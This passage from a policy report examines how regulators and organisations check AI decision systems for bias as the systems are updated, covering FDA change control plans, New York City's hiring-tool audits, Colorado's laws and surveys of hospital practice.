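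The people a system assesses will not see its bias profile. Equality bodies will be able to request documents through the authorities that supervise compliance with the AI Act, but someone refused a job has no right to know which measure of fairness the developer chose, as Napolitano points out.

### Approving changes in advance: US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure similar to the exemption in Article 43(4), except that a regulator reviews the plan. Since December 2022, the makers of medical devices have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan along with their application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

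- A description of the planned changes. It should say what will change, whether staff or software will make the changes, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ by hospital or patient.
- A protocol for making them. This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version against set criteria, release it and inform users.
- An impact assessment. It compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and considers their combined effect.

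The plan for the app described earlier, which checks photographs of moles, could allow retraining every three months if each new version finds at least 88% of cancers in both light and dark skin. A version that found 94% in light skin and 78% in dark skin would fail, and the maker would keep the old one. The test needs enough cases, though. If the true rate is 90%, a sample of 400 cancers in dark skin gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a maker whose users are mostly light-skinned may take years to collect that many.

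The plans can cover automatic learning, but devices that keep learning on their own appear to be very rare. In the 2019 discussion paper that introduced the plans, the FDA wrote that the AI software it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms. Its public list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025 but did not record which ones learn during use. The procedure is therefore stronger evidence that a regulator can approve planned retraining than that it can supervise continuous updating.

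### New York City's yearly audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the best-known test of a mandatory bias audit, since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor compares how often people are selected, or how often they score above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must meet, and it doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

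Few employers have published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer with no tool covered by the law from one that is ignoring it.

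The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the first two years of enforcement, but this is poor evidence that problems are rare, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the right place.

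Even an employer that complied fully would not catch bias quickly in a tool that changes every week. Suppose a tool shortlists 20% of men and 20% of women for 39 weeks, and then a retraining reduces the women's rate to 14% for the remaining 13 weeks. An audit that pools the whole year would show a women's rate of 18.5%, which is 0.93 of the men's rate, while the current version's ratio is 0.7. The employer could use that audit for another year, during which the tool might change 52 more times.

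Pooling data from several employers can cause a similar problem. As with the recruiters' agents, a bias against women at one firm could cancel out a bias against men at another. The city's rules allow pooling if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. A yearly audit would be more informative if it reported results by version and by employer, where there are enough applicants, and if a new version triggered a new test.

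### Colorado and other states

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on AI used in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would have had to review each high-risk system for discrimination every year and repeat an impact assessment after a substantial change. Much like Article 43(4), the law exempted changes caused by continued learning if they had been predetermined in the initial assessment.

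Those duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026. The new version applies from 1 January 2027 and focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and letting people correct their data or ask for human review. It no longer requires a yearly review for discrimination. An explanation may help one applicant challenge a refusal, but it doesn't show that a system has started refusing a whole group more often.

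Colorado has kept a stricter rule for insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits. They must test their models for unfair discrimination and keep evaluating how the models perform, including any drift. The state applied this rule to life insurers in 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Few other rules in force require both discrimination testing and monitoring in use.

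Other states rely more on liability. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not require them to test for one. Under California's employment regulations, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count for or against an employer in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to keep testing.

### Do organisations check?

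The best survey evidence comes from US hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had evaluated one for bias. The 44% figure overstates how many hospitals monitor bias continuously, since a hospital that tested one model once before using it could also answer yes.

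Public records on medical devices contain even less about demographic groups. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined the FDA's summaries of 692 AI devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after launch. Some makers may have collected such data without publishing them, but a hospital relying on the summaries would usually have no figures by group to compare with its own results.

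No comparable survey shows how many employers, lenders or welfare agencies measure bias in systems already in use. The cases described earlier range from Amsterdam, which checked its welfare model during a live pilot, to Rotterdam, which had not tested its own for bias. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those that had developed their own models, were more likely to evaluate their models locally, which suggests that money and expertise matter. Patients at poorer hospitals that buy their models from a vendor are therefore less likely to have anyone checking how well those models work for them.
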